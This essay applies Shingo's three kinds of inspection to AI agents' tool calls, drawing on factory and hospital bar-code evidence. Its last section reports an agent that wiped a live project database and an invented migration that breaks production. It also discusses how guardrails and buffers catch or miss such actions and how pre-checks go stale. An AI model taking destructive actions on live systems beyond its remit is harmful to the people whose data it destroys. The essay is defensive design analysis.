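# Shingo's source, judgment and informative inspection, applied to the actions of AI agents

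## What are Shingo's three kinds of inspection?

Shigeo Shingo was a Japanese industrial engineer. Robinson (2017), in *Modern Approaches to Manufacturing Improvement*, credits him with developing Toyota's production system alongside Taiichi Ohno and with inventing poka-yoke (mistake-proofing). Shingo sorted inspection into three kinds, according to when a check happens and what people do with the result. Judgment inspection sorts finished output into acceptable and defective. Informative inspection finds defects after a step and feeds that information back, so that the process produces fewer of them. Source inspection checks, before a step runs, that the conditions for doing it correctly are present. Shingo's *Zero Quality Control*, published in English in 1986, describes the scheme and gives 112 examples of mistake-proofing devices, most of which cost less than $100 to install. Engineers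 who let AI models act on files, accounts and databases face a similar choice about where to put their checks.

### From sorting to feedback

Shingo at first thought judgment inspection was the only kind. In a chapter that Robinson reprinted, he recalled being taught that inspection meant comparing products with a standard, mainly to remove the bad ones. When checking every piece was too much trouble, he took samples. He assumed that human work would always produce some defects, and vaguely supposed that stricter inspection would reduce them.

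Stricter sorting catches a larger share of the bad units, but the process goes on making as many as before. In *Conceitos e características de sistemas poka-yokes*, a review of the literature on mistake-proofing, Vidor and Saurin (2011) note that judgment inspection usually comes late, on whole production lots, when it can keep a defective product from the customer but cannot prevent the defect. In a service, it cannot protect the customer either. Little observes in *Informative Inspection and Daily Work* that by the time of inspection the customer has already received the bad service, and the provider can only make amends.

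*Yet Another Post About Poka-Yoke* (Baudin, 2013) describes a cheap remedy for a packaging machine that sometimes puts out an empty box. A jet of air across the conveyor blows off the empty boxes before they reach customers, but nobody learns that the machine is malfunctioning. If the device also triggers the andon, the signal that alerts people to trouble on a production line, somebody comes to look at the machine. The device then provides information about the process as well as sorting its output.

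Shingo learned the idea of feedback from statistical methods, which he first heard of in 1951 and thought the best technique around. In a passage that Baudin quotes, he says he needed 26 years to get free of their spell. In statistical process control, staff measure samples at intervals and plot the results on a chart, with limits normally set three standard deviations either side of the average. They attribute variation inside the limits to chance. A point outside them suggests a particular cause, such as a worn tool, which someone then looks for before the process turns out many more bad units. Grout and Downs, in *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC*, class this as informative inspection because the result goes back into the process. Shingo kept the feedback but gave up sampling, objecting that some defects get through between samples and that in practice the correction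 came too slowly.

### Errors and defects

The step from informative to source inspection depends on the difference between an error and a defect. An error is a wrong action or missing condition, and a defect is the bad result it causes. A worker who picks up the wrong bolt has made an error, but the product has no defect until the bolt is in it.

Shingo claims that errors cause defects and that time passes between the two. Grout and Downs quote him as saying that defects "are the results of neglecting those errors". If somebody or something notices the error in that interval and acts on it, no defect occurs. Shingo did not expect people to stop making errors. *Improving Quality*, from the manufacturer Quartzdyne, quotes him as saying "What we absolutely cannot prevent are errors". His aim is to keep those errors from generating defects.

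Little explains a diagram from Shingo's book that shows two routes to improvement. On the short route, source inspection, a check finds the error and someone corrects it, so the work goes ahead without a defect. On the long route, informative inspection, the error goes unnoticed and produces a defect, and people act on the cause only after feedback and study. Each lesson on this route therefore requires at least one defective unit. Shingo went on to argue that only the short route can bring defects to zero.

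Later writers often don't distinguish errors from defects. Vidor and Saurin compared 19 definitions of poka-yoke and found that 73% mention preventing defects or detecting errors without explaining the difference. They classify a device that detects defects as reactive and one that detects errors as proactive, because catching the error prevents the defect. "Source inspection" also has an unrelated meaning in purchasing, where a buyer's representative visits a supplier's factory to examine the goods.

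### Self-checks and successive checks

When a check has to come after the step, Shingo wanted it done as soon as possible. In a successive check, which is a form of informative inspection, each worker examines the previous station's work before adding to it. Baudin says workers on some assembly lines do this by touching every component the previous station should have installed. Quartzdyne requires that its successive checks cover every unit, that someone other than the person who did the work judge it, and that the operator responsible be told of a defect at once and stop to correct the cause.

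The speed of this feedback depends on how much unfinished work sits between the stations. Suppose a station completes one unit a minute and sixty units wait in the queue after it. The next worker reaches a faulty unit an hour after the fault occurred, and by then the first station may have made sixty more with the same fault. With one unit in the queue, the delay is about a minute. Grout and Downs therefore say that successive checks give rapid feedback provided that stocks of work in progress are low.

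A self-check is informative inspection by the worker who did the step, straight after doing it, so no unit waits in a queue to be checked. The worker still remembers the unit and may recognise what changed just before it went wrong, such as a new batch of parts or an interruption. Shingo therefore preferred self-checks to successive checks wherever they were possible. Vidor and Saurin report that he also preferred them because people would rather find their own mistakes than have someone else point them out. Successive checks still have the advantage of independence, because a worker who has misunderstood the job may approve a faulty result through the same misunderstanding. Shingo addressed this by giving the worker a device that makes omissions visible, so that the check depends less on the worker's own opinion of the work.

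Grout and Downs recommend these two checks only where source inspection is impossible, or where nobody yet understands the process well enough to know which conditions matter.

### Two devices, step by step

A poka-yoke is a mistake-proofing device. Two examples from Grout and Downs show that not all such devices prevent defects, so not all of them perform source inspection.

Shingo's own example concerns a product with two push buttons. The worker must put a spring under each, and sometimes forgets one. The remedy was a small dish:

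1. The worker counts two springs out of a bin and puts them in the dish.
2. The worker assembles the product, taking the springs from the dish.
3. The worker looks at the dish. If a spring is still there, the product lacks one, and the worker opens it up and puts the spring in.

The worker who assembled the unit checks the dish afterward, so by Shingo's definitions this is a self-check. If a spring was left out, a defective unit exists for a few seconds, but repairing it takes almost no effort. The check fails when the worker takes only one spring from the bin and fits it, because the dish is then empty even though the product is defective.

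The other device comes from General Motors, where a machine welds nuts to a sheet metal panel so that workers can bolt parts to it later. The nuts feed in automatically underneath the panel, out of the operator's sight. When the feeder jammed, the machine went through its cycle anyway and welded nothing. Sometimes the fault came to light only when the car's body was already welded together and a worker found no nut for a bolt to go into, which could mean a major repair. Engineers drilled a hole through the electrode that holds the nut and ran a wire through it, insulated so that it could touch only the nut. The sequence then became:

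1. The operator loads the panel and the feeder delivers a nut, or fails to.
2. If a nut is in place, current flows through it from the wire, and the machine completes its cycle.
3. If no nut is there, no current flows, and the machine stays idle.

Here the check comes before the weld and tests a condition for welding correctly. Grout and Downs call it source inspection. Misfeeds still happen, but they don't produce panels without nuts. The wire detects only whether metal is touching it, so it would not catch a nut with a damaged thread, which conducts just as well.

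*What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, a chapter that a US health agency published for hospitals, separates how a device detects a problem from how it responds, whichever kind of inspection it serves. The dish detects a problem by counting and responds with a visible cue that the worker has to notice. The wire detects a problem by physical contact and shuts the process down. Designers usually prefer a shutdown because it depends less on anyone's attention.

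The kind of inspection depends on where the check sits and what is done with its result. If the electrical contact is moved from the welder to the next station, where it tests whether each panel has arrived with its nut, it serves a successive check, and any panel that fails is already defective. If the same contact is moved to the end of the line, where it only diverts bad panels to a scrap bin, it performs judgment inspection. Baudin would not call the scrap-bin version a poka-yoke, since it does nothing to stop the next bad panel.

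Writers disagree about what counts as a poka-yoke. Robinson defines it as something that guarantees an error will never recur once its cause is known, but his own example does not meet that standard. Workers at a truck plant in India kept their wrenches in a bucket of bright paint, so that any bolt they had forgotten to tighten stood out as unpainted. Like the dish, the paint shows an omission after it happens, and workers can still forget a bolt. Baudin, quoting Shingo in support, also counts devices that detect defects, but he limits the term to human error and excludes machine malfunction. By his definition, the General Motors wire, which guards against a jammed feeder, may not be a poka-yoke, though it is still source inspection.

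All these devices work only if somebody knows the right action in advance. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?* borrows a distinction from the psychologist Donald Norman between slips, where a person means to do the right thing but does something else, and mistakes, where the intention is wrong. Shingo's devices work better against slips. The dish helps a worker who knows that two springs belong in the product, but it wouldn't help one who had the wrong product in front of them.

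### Looking upstream or within the step

Shingo distinguished two kinds of source inspection by where they look for the cause of a defect. Vertical source inspection traces the cause to an earlier step in the process and puts the check there. Horizontal source inspection looks for the cause within the step itself and checks that step's conditions before it runs.

The General Motors wire is an example of horizontal source inspection. It checks for the nut at the welder just before the weld, and it works whatever the reason the nut is missing. It doesn't fix the cause, so the machine stops each time the feeder jams. If the jams came from rough edges left on the nuts by an earlier cutting operation, checking the cutting tool before each run would be vertical source inspection, and it would prevent those stoppages. The wire would still be worth keeping, because the feeder could jam for other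 reasons. Vidor and Saurin relay Shingo's warning that engineers should look at how one process affects the others before adding source inspection, because a check when the parts are made may make a check at assembly unnecessary.

### Why "zero quality control" inspects every unit

Shingo called his whole approach zero quality control. Grout and Downs call the name a misnomer insofar as it suggests a factory without inspection, because source inspection, self-checks and successive checks all cover 100 percent of the output. The zero is better read as a target for defects, and Robinson treats "zero-defect manufacturing" as another name for the approach.

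Shingo wanted every unit checked because he was looking for faults that can affect just one. A worn tool spoils one unit after another, so a sample will probably reveal it, but a forgotten spring affects only a single unit. An inspector who examines one unit in fifty has a 2 percent chance of seeing it.

Shingo had once settled for samples because checking every unit by hand would be expensive. Devices reduce the labour. A glance at a dish takes a moment, and the wire in the electrode takes no one's time. Baudin requires that a device add no labour, because operators under pressure will stop using one that does. A bar code that a worker must scan by hand fails this requirement, while one that a reader picks up as the part moves along a belt meets it. He thinks a check that finds no defect in a million consecutive units is probably unnecessary, so the factory can switch to checking the first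 and last pieces of each run, and later drop the check.

### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

In software, the worker at the station may be an agent, which is an AI model that pursues a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. The model itself only produces output such as text. To do anything more, it issues a tool call, a request to a program with named arguments, which may change something outside the model. For example, a shop's agent refunding a customer might call a program that looks up orders, read the reply, and then call a payment program with the order number and the amount. The harness is the software around the model that receives these calls and decides whether to run them. It returns each result to the model, which then makes another call or ends the task.

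## Why did Shingo hold that only checks before a step prevent defects, and does the evidence agree?

Shingo developed his argument in factories, and hospitals later adopted the same kind of check, so both offer evidence on it before anyone applies it to an agent's tool calls. Part of the argument is logic, and part is a claim about how work goes wrong. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. Every defect has a cause, a wrong action or a missing condition, that exists before the defect does.
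2. Sorting finished output doesn't change how many defects the process makes.
3. Feedback needs at least one defect to learn from.
4. Sampling delays the feedback, and the process can make more defects in the meantime.
5. Therefore only a check of the conditions before every cycle can bring defects to zero.

### Which premises need evidence

The claim that sorting does not lower the defect rate is true almost by definition. Judgment inspection means sorting without feedback, so if the defect rate falls because someone acted on what the sorters found, the inspection has become informative.

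The claim that every defect has an earlier cause is close to true by definition. Grout and Downs quote Shingo as realising that a defect was "the result of some condition or action", and it is hard to think of a bad unit that would count against this. Behind it is a stronger idea that does need evidence, which is that the cause appears early enough, and is visible enough, for a check to catch it before the defect occurs. A check can catch a missing weld nut in time, but if a cutting tool snaps halfway through a cut, a check before the cut would have found it whole.

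Ordinary variation is harder to fit into Shingo's view. A machine that dispenses a pound of oil delivers slightly more or less each time because of small changes in temperature, pressure and other conditions. If the tolerance is tight, some parts will fall outside it even though nobody made a mistake and no condition was missing. Those small changes together can still be called the cause, but they give an engineer nothing in particular to check before the next part.

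The claim that feedback needs a defect holds for yes-or-no faults such as a forgotten spring, but it fails for many things measured on a scale. A control chart's limits are based on the usual spread of the process, not on whether the part will work. Suppose a shaft is usable if its diameter is within 0.10 mm of the target, and the process normally stays within 0.03 mm. A shaft that is 0.05 mm too wide is still usable, but it falls outside the chart's limits, so somebody looks for the cause and may find a worn tool before it has spoiled any parts. In Lean Blog's *Professor John Grout, A Deep Dive On Mistake Proofing And Lean*, a podcast interview from 2022, Grout recommends finding out why the point went over the limit and resolving it "without ever making a defect". Informative inspection of measurements can therefore prevent some defects, contrary to Shingo's claim that only checks before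 a step can do so.

Designers can also prevent defects with no check at all. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?* gives the example of workers who sometimes mix up the left-hand and right-hand versions of a part. If the designer makes the part symmetrical, it fits on either side and the error can't happen. Shingo's conclusion is better read as comparing the three kinds of inspection than as a claim about every way of improving a process.

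Even on that reading, the premises show only that checks after a step can't guarantee zero defects, at least for yes-or-no faults, because the first bad unit always gets made. It doesn't follow that checks before the step will achieve zero defects. To do that, they have to cover every condition that matters and work every time. *Mistake-Proofing the Design of Health Care Processes*, a book from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives the example of a device that fails 1 percent of the time. The device cuts the chance of harm from the cause it guards against from about 5 in 100 to 5 in 10,000, which is a large gain but isn't zero.

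The book also describes two women who died during a routine heart procedure, in the same room in January 2002, because staff had given them nitrous oxide instead of oxygen. Pins on the oxygen regulator should have stopped it from fitting the nitrous oxide outlet, but one pin had broken off. The outlet was also hard to see, and AHRQ speculates that staff tolerated the poor view because they relied on the pins. A check before a step can make people less careful about the errors it seems to prevent, and they may not notice that the check is broken until they need it.

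### The dispute with statistical quality control

Shingo wanted his approach to replace statistical quality control. His main complaint was that defects go undetected between samples. If staff measure one unit in fifty and a tool breaks at a random moment, the process makes about 25 bad units on average before the next measurement. He also objected that control charts hold the defect rate at its current level instead of pushing it towards zero, because their limits come from the process's past performance.

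Grout came across these criticisms in 1991, when he was about to teach a university course in statistical quality control and had to decide who was right. Grout and Downs concluded that the answer depends on the type of defect. For yes-or-no defects, they regard Shingo's method, when it works by informative inspection, as a special case of statistical control. They consider Shingo's method less effective than control charts for defects caused by variation in a measured quantity.

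A little algebra makes the special case plausible. On a control chart for yes-or-no data, with an average defect rate of *p* and samples of *n* units, the upper limit is

*p* + 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Shingo's checks look at units one at a time, so *n* is 1, and a defective unit scores 1 on the chart, which is above the limit whenever *p* is less than 10 percent. The formula is crude for single units, but it leads to the same instruction Shingo gave, which is to stop and look for a cause after every defect in any reasonably good process.

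Measured variation is different because a process can produce defects even when it is working as usual. Grout told Lean Blog that Shingo's main mistake was to treat every defect as a sign that the process needed correcting. He thinks Shingo confused the engineer's limit, which separates parts that work from parts that don't, with the statistician's limit, which separates usual variation from unusual variation. Adjusting a stable process in response to individual bad parts can make it worse.

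Suppose a machine is centred correctly and its tolerance limits lie two standard deviations either side of the target. About 4.6 percent of its parts will be defective. If an operator resets the machine after each part to correct for that part's deviation, each new part carries its own random deviation minus that of the part before it. The variance doubles, the standard deviation rises by 41 percent, and about 16 percent of the parts are defective. W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician, used to demonstrate this effect by dropping marbles through a funnel and moving the funnel after each drop.

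This objection applies to self-checks and successive checks, where somebody reacts to a finished part. It is weaker against source inspection, because a device that tests for a nut before each weld doesn't reset anything. How often such a device is wrong may still matter. AHRQ points out that checking every unit raises more false alarms than checking a sample, even at the same false-positive rate (the share of good units flagged). A test that wrongly flags 0.3 percent of good units produces about one false alarm a day on a daily sample of 300, and 30 on a daily run of 10,000. Staff may not be able to investigate that many.

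Grout and Downs also reply to Shingo's complaint that correction is slow under statistical control. They accept that his checks reveal defects sooner than sampling does, but they see no reason why anyone would act on them sooner. Shingo himself wrote that defects won't fall unless workers change how they work when defects occur. Whether they do depends on the managers and the workers, so correction could be slow in his system too.

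A device that shuts the machine down partly addresses this point, since the General Motors welder stays idle whether or not anyone responds. But people can remove a device. AHRQ mentions an informal survey of factory workers who owned table saws, most of whom had removed the blade guard because it got in the way.

The two approaches can also work together. In Grout's account, a point outside the control chart's limits shows that something unusual has happened. An engineer who investigates and finds the cause then knows one more condition for good work and can build a source inspection to test for it. *The limited role of statistical quality control in a zero-defect environment* (1990) also kept a role for statistics alongside mistake-proofing devices, self-checks and source inspection.

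Baudin, in *When to Use Statistics, One-Piece Flow, or Mistake-Proofing to Improve Quality*, thinks the two camps were describing different industries. Shingo worked mostly with car makers, while Mikel Harry, who promoted the statistical programme Six Sigma, came from electronics. Baudin's example is a furnace for silicon wafers, where both kinds of problem occur in one machine. The furnace treats a load of 200 wafers, worth about $250,000, and the wafers at both ends tend to be treated differently from those in the middle. Engineers use statistically designed experiments to reduce this unevenness.

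The same furnace had another problem, which happened too rarely for a control chart to help. Operators read the name of the program from a sheet and typed it in, and about four times a year one of them loaded the wrong program and ruined the whole load, which cost a quarter of a million dollars each time. A $50,000 controller that prevented the wrong program from running paid for itself almost at once.

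Baudin generalises from what he observed at makers of car parts. He presents the figures as orders of magnitude:

| Share of parts defective | Main problem | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 3% | The process can't hold its tolerances | Statistical methods and process engineering |
| 3% to 1% | People find problems too late | Moving parts one at a time, in order, between adjacent stations |
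| 1% to 15 per million | Human error on individual parts | Mistake-proofing |

If he is right, Shingo's checks matter most once a process is already good, and a factory that can't hold its tolerances would waste its money on them.

### What factories reported

Most of the factory evidence is case reports from people who were promoting the method. Shingo says in *Zero Quality Control* that successive checks cut the defect rate to between a fifth and a tenth of its previous value within a month, "without exception." That phrase would be suspicious for any industrial result, and the figure has no comparison group. Factories tend to bring in a consultant when defects are unusually high, so some of them would have improved anyway.

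If the figure is accurate, it supports only part of his argument. Successive checks are informative inspection, so a drop of 80 to 90 percent would mean that quick feedback alone removes most defects. Baudin reports a similar result for production lines that move parts one at a time, where the share of defective parts fell by at least half and sometimes by as much as 90 percent. Both results are consistent with Shingo's claim that feedback can't eliminate defects entirely, but they also suggest that most of the improvement is possible without source inspection.

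The best-known case of zero defects lasted a single month. Accounts of Shingo's career usually place it in 1977, on an assembly line at a washing-machine plant in Shizuoka owned by the Japanese manufacturer Matsushita. That date fits his remark that he needed 26 years from 1951 to free himself from statistics.

The strength of the evidence from a month without defects depends on how many units the line made. If each unit has a probability *p* of being defective, the chance of seeing no defects in *n* units is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which stays above 5 percent as long as *p* is below roughly 3/*n*. A line that made 30,000 units without a defect could therefore still have an underlying rate of one in 10,000, or about three defects in an average month. Without the volume, we can't tell how low the underlying rate is likely to be.

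*The Best Factory in the World* describes a later visit to the Shizuoka plant by Norman Bodek, whose company published Shingo's books in English. During the visit, an operator found a defect, and the whole line stopped for a few minutes while supervisors fixed the problem. The plant evidently still made occasional defects and relied on people to notice them afterward.

The most striking number comes from a system for picking parts. Each bin has a light above it and an infrared beam across its opening, and a computer lights the bins that an order needs. The sequence is:

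1. The worker reaches into a lit bin and takes the part, and the light goes out.
2. If the worker reaches into the wrong bin, an alarm sounds.
3. The packing station won't operate until every light is off.

According to AHRQ, the system cut omitted parts from 400 per million to 2 per million, and workers picked much faster than they had from paper orders. AHRQ doesn't say how the comparison was designed. Grout gave Lean Blog a starting figure of 200 per million. The discrepancy hardly changes the conclusion that omissions became very rare, but it shows that such figures are reported inconsistently.

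It's also unclear what the system proves about source inspection. The lock on the packing station catches an omission after the worker has finished picking, so it is informative inspection for the picking step, but it also checks a condition before the packing step. The lights make the error less likely by showing the worker where to reach. Nobody has reported how much of the improvement came from the lock and how much from the lights.

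Dropping a late check can also let defects go unnoticed for longer. Lean Blog's host, Mark Graban, worked at General Motors in 1995, when an engine plant stopped having workers start each finished engine, on the reasoning that the plant now built quality in. After that, an engine's first real test came when somebody tried to drive the finished Cadillac off the line. One engine with an oversized hole in its block poured out black smoke. By then, the machine that drilled the hole could have made 2,000 more bad parts.

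### What hospitals measured

*Shigeo Shingo*, a textbook chapter on his ideas, reports the criticism that source inspection works well only in manufacturing. The chapter's reasons are that farms depend on weather and soil, that clerical work involves a steady rate of typing errors, and that nobody can write a message that its reader is certain to understand. Hospitals offer a test of this criticism because they aren't factories and many of them have installed a check that comes before the step.

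In a typical system, a nurse about to give a drug scans a bar code on the patient's wristband and another on the drug. A computer compares both with the doctor's order and warns the nurse if they don't match. The scan checks the drug and the patient before the nurse gives the dose, so it is source inspection for that step. Hospital researchers call a dose that went wrong a "medication error", but in Shingo's terms it is a defect, because the patient has already had the wrong drug or missed the right one.

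Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, studied an academic medical centre while it was introducing a bar-code system. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses, some on units that had the system and some on units that didn't yet. Not counting early or late doses as errors, they saw errors in 11.5 percent of doses without the system and 6.8 percent with it, a relative reduction of 41 percent. Two clinicians judged which errors could have harmed the patient. Again not counting timing, 3.1 percent of doses had a potentially harmful error without the system and 1.6 percent with it.

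This is much better evidence than the factory reports. Observers counted the errors directly, on thousands of doses in each condition, and the paper describes its method. But the researchers didn't assign units to the system at random. The system also combined the scan with electronic medication records, so the study doesn't show how much the scan contributed by itself.

The paper also reports that staff made errors at a rate of 6.1 percent when they copied doctors' orders into the medication record without the new system. Units with the system had no such errors, probably because orders reached the record electronically and nobody had to copy them. If so, the only type of error that fell to zero did so because the hospital removed the step. The step that got a new check before it still went wrong in nearly 7 percent of doses.

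An earlier study by the same group, *Medication dispensing errors and potential adverse drug events* (2006), comes closest to testing Shingo's objection to sampling. It covered a 735-bed hospital's pharmacy, which introduced bar codes in three set-ups. In two of them, staff scanned every dose. In the third, they scanned only one dose when sending out several of the same drug. HealthDay's *Pharmacy Bar Code System Cuts Dispensing Errors* reports that scanning every dose cut the errors it was meant to catch by 93 to 96 percent. Scanning one dose per batch cut them by 60 percent, but the potentially harmful ones became 2.4 times as common.

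Shingo would have expected sampling to do worse, though perhaps not to raise the number of dangerous errors. Staff may have trusted a whole batch after a single good scan and looked at the rest less closely. This was again a before-and-after study, so the three set-ups may also have differed in other ways, such as the drugs they handled. The gap between 60 percent and more than 90 percent is still the best evidence for his insistence on checking every unit.

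Results elsewhere vary with the setting. Helmons (2009) compared errors before and after a hospital introduced bar-code checks and found 58 percent fewer errors on its medical and surgical wards, excluding timing errors. In intensive care, the total number of errors didn't change. AHRQ PSNet's *Bar code technology and medication administration error* (2010) summarises a systematic review by Young, Slebodnik and Sands, who found no clear reduction in errors, though the scans detected errors that ordinary methods had missed. Some of the apparent failures to reduce errors may therefore come from better counting.

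Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* (Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues, 2021) again used a before-and-after design without a control group. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed interviews and other qualitative studies, and concluded that hospitals commonly use bar codes but have several difficulties putting them into practice. Source inspection can work outside manufacturing, contrary to what critics claimed. It cuts errors by about half on ordinary wards, and by more where the task is as narrow as matching a drug to an order. None of these studies found that a check alone eliminated errors.

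### Knowing the right action in advance

A bar-code scan compares the drug in the nurse's hand with the doctor's order. If the doctor ordered the wrong drug, the scan finds a match and the patient gets the wrong drug. Every check of this kind can detect only a difference between the work and a reference, such as an order, a drawing or a count of two springs.

This condition limits the whole argument. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?* argues that it is why Shingo's devices suit slips, where only the execution is wrong, better than mistakes, where the intention is wrong. Designers can build a device against a slip because the right action is already known when the person starts. In a mistake, the person has the wrong action in mind, and usually nobody has recorded the right one where a device could use it. The chapter adds in a footnote that Shingo's translator might have avoided the word "mistake"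 after reading Norman, and that "slip-proofing" might have been a better name.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and the psychologist James Reason divided actions more finely, by how much thought they take. Turning on a stove takes almost none, and errors at that level are slips. A cook whose pot boils over applies a stored rule and turns down the heat. A cook whose burner stays cold on high has to reason about what might be wrong. A device can easily guard against errors in the first kind of action, and it can do so in the second if someone has written the rule down and the device can recognise when it applies. For the third kind, a designer has very little to base a device on.

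Checks before surgery can help prevent operations on the wrong part of the body, but they don't work equally well in every case. Grout told Lean Blog that at one time a quarter of orthopaedic surgeons would make this mistake at some point in their career. Hospitals responded with a protocol in which the patient signs the place where the surgeon is to cut and, before starting, the surgical team pauses to agree on what they are about to do. A surgeon who cuts only through a signature is much less likely to operate on the wrong arm. Grout considers the protocol imperfect, partly because some operations have no outside incision to sign. An anaesthetist he asked about such a case evidently didn't know how the protocol worked there.

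The signature doesn't show whether the patient needs the operation. Graban described seeing two surgeons about a damaged disc in his back. One said that without immediate surgery his foot and leg would stay numb for life. The other showed him research suggesting that patients do better if they wait and let the body try to heal first. Either surgeon could have followed the protocol perfectly. For questions like this, Grout advises collecting several opinions without letting anyone know what the others said, so that each person stays responsible for their own. He thinks this is the only remedy for errors of judgment, and that simply adding checkers makes each one feel less responsible.

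According to *What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, every routine action and every rule was once something a person had to work out by deliberate reasoning. Once someone has worked it out, a designer can build the answer into a device. Source inspection, Shingo's ideal, therefore often depends on informative inspection of earlier defects to show which conditions to check.

Baudin's wafer furnace had both sorts of problem. The controller could stop an operator from loading the wrong program because the plant's records already listed which program each load needed. The engineers who wrote those programs had no such record to check against, so they had to experiment.

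## What is a step, an error and a defect when the work is an agent's action?

An agent that sends the right command to the wrong database is much like the operator who typed the wrong program name into Baudin's furnace. In an invented example, a company has two databases: production, which its customers use, and staging, a copy on which engineers try out changes. An engineer tells an agent to migrate the staging database, which means running a script that changes its structure. The script deletes a column of delivery notes that the next version of the company's software won't need. But the agent's connection points to production, where the current version still reads that column whenever a customer places an order. The agent runs the script, and orders start to fail.

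*Incident 1676* (2026) in the AI Incident Database describes a similar case from July 2026. A developer let an agent running Claude Opus 5 repair the database of a personal project. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a database tool, that needs a disposable "shadow" database, and gave it the address of the live database instead. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The project lost all 22 of its tables, though the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

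### The wrong call and the unwanted change

For an agent, a step is running one tool call. An error is a wrong call, or a missing condition that makes an ordinary call wrong. A defect is the unwanted change outside the model. In the invented example, the error is running the script while connected to production, and the defect is the missing column there.

Reading the script would not reveal this error, because the script would have been correct on staging. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a real loss of this kind. The agent had picked up the production address from a settings file in its working folder. Without that file, the same command would have run on a local database and done no harm. In Shingo's terms, checking the settings file when the session starts would be vertical source inspection, and checking the connection just before the command runs would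 be horizontal source inspection.

Some errors never become defects because the tool refuses the call. *StateMirror* (2026), which describes a system for checking a coding agent's assumptions before its calls run, gives the example of an agent that tries to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file but puts 100 where the search tool expects a file name. No file named 100 exists, so the harness would have rejected the call even without the check. Catching the error earlier saves the agent a failed attempt but prevents no damage.

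Other errors become defects several steps later. A call that only reads data changes nothing outside the model, but the agent may act on what it read. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, warns that when a call silently fails, any claim the agent bases on it will carry the same fault.

A task can also go wrong when every call in it is reasonable. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, and posts a message based on the summary to a staff chat channel. Reading logs and notifying the team are both normal, and the harm comes from the flow of data from one to the other. To catch it, somebody has to treat the whole task as one step.

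Shingo's three inspections would each deal differently with the wrong database:

- Source inspection: before the script runs, the harness looks up which database the connection reaches and refuses to continue unless it is staging.
- Informative inspection: after orders start to fail, the team traces the failure to the connection and changes the agent's settings so that the next migration goes to the right place.
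- Judgment inspection: someone compares the finished migration with what the engineer asked for and marks it as bad, by which time production has already lost the column.

### Why there is usually nothing left to sort

Judgment inspection is of some use in a factory because finished goods wait there before they ship. In a comment on *Using Poka-Yoke Techniques for Early Defect Detection* (2014), a post on Baudin's blog, a reader recalls a 1989 conversation with Shingo in which checks were ranked by how far a bad unit can travel. With a check at the source, no bad unit exists. With a self-check, one exists but doesn't reach the next worker. With a successive check, it reaches the next worker but not the final customer. Ranking the self-check above the successive check assumes that people make a thing in one place and use it in another.

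A tool call that writes to a live system removes that distance, because it makes and delivers its product at the same time. When the script finishes, customers already depend on the altered database. Little described the same problem in services, where inspection comes too late to protect the customer. *Mistake-Proofing* (Chase and Stewart, 1995) explains the difference using a business's back and front offices. To the customer, a failure that staff correct in the back office never happened, but one in the front office can never be completely corrected. An agent that writes to production is working in the front office.

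Engineers can create a back office by putting a buffer between an agent's work and its effect. An email can wait as a draft, and code can wait on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version unchanged until someone merges the two. *Skill Issues* (2026) applies the same idea to a company's data. The program creates a development branch, transforms the data there, and merges the result into production only if the run succeeds. With a buffer, a reviewer can again sort the work and throw away what is bad before anyone depends on it.

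Agents already use such buffers heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a database provider, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back changes 50 times as often. Agents also branch to try several alternatives and keep one, so these figures don't show how many defects the buffers stopped.

Chen and colleagues built a buffer for whole tasks. Their system, Cordon, works in this order:

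1. The agent's changes to local files go into a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real.
2. Messages and other outgoing actions go into an outbox and stay there.
3. Cordon records which results fed into which later actions, so that it can trace a secret from a log file to a chat message.
4. When the task is ready, Cordon checks everything together. It then releases the changes and messages, or discards them.

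The team tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. With no safeguard, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Checks that the team modelled on existing defences stopped 14, missed 26, and detected 5 only after the effect had become permanent or externally visible. Cordon stopped all 45 in time, but the team wrote the tasks around the kinds of risk it looks for, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how often it would miss harm elsewhere. The five late detections matter more for Shingo's argument, because the checks recognised the harm but too late to prevent it.

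A buffer can't hold every action, because an agent that needs a supplier's reply before it can continue has to send its message. Conditions can also change while the work waits. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which follows coding agents through the release of new software, reports a case in which the required tests still referred to an earlier version of the code that the change was to be merged into. Its release process therefore ties each approval to one exact version. Merging is also a step with its own preconditions.

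### Where the step begins and ends

The kind of inspection depends on what counts as the step. Suppose the harness blocks a migration because the connection points to production. If the step is the model writing a tool call, the written call is the finished product, and the harness is doing judgment inspection by sorting calls into acceptable and defective. If the step is the program carrying out the call, the harness is doing source inspection, because it checks a condition before the step begins. The lock on the packing station in the parts-picking system could also be classified either way.

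Both descriptions are correct, but the second is more useful for predicting harm. A wrong call doesn't change the database until a program runs it, so the boundary that matters is the moment the live state changes.

A refusal can also give the model useful information. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes guardrails that examine each proposed call and pass it, block it or return corrective feedback. If the agent runs out of retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. This is source inspection for the execution, and the feedback makes it informative inspection for the model's next attempt at writing the call. The only defective product is the text of a call that never ran.

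A check made before an action can be out of date by the time the action happens. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that check a condition and then write to a PostgreSQL database as a separate operation. In the trials, a second program changed something between the check and the write. Some changes were harmless, but others, such as withdrawing permission for the action, made the write unsafe. With the separate check, 45.5 percent of trials ended in unsafe writes, the same as with no check.

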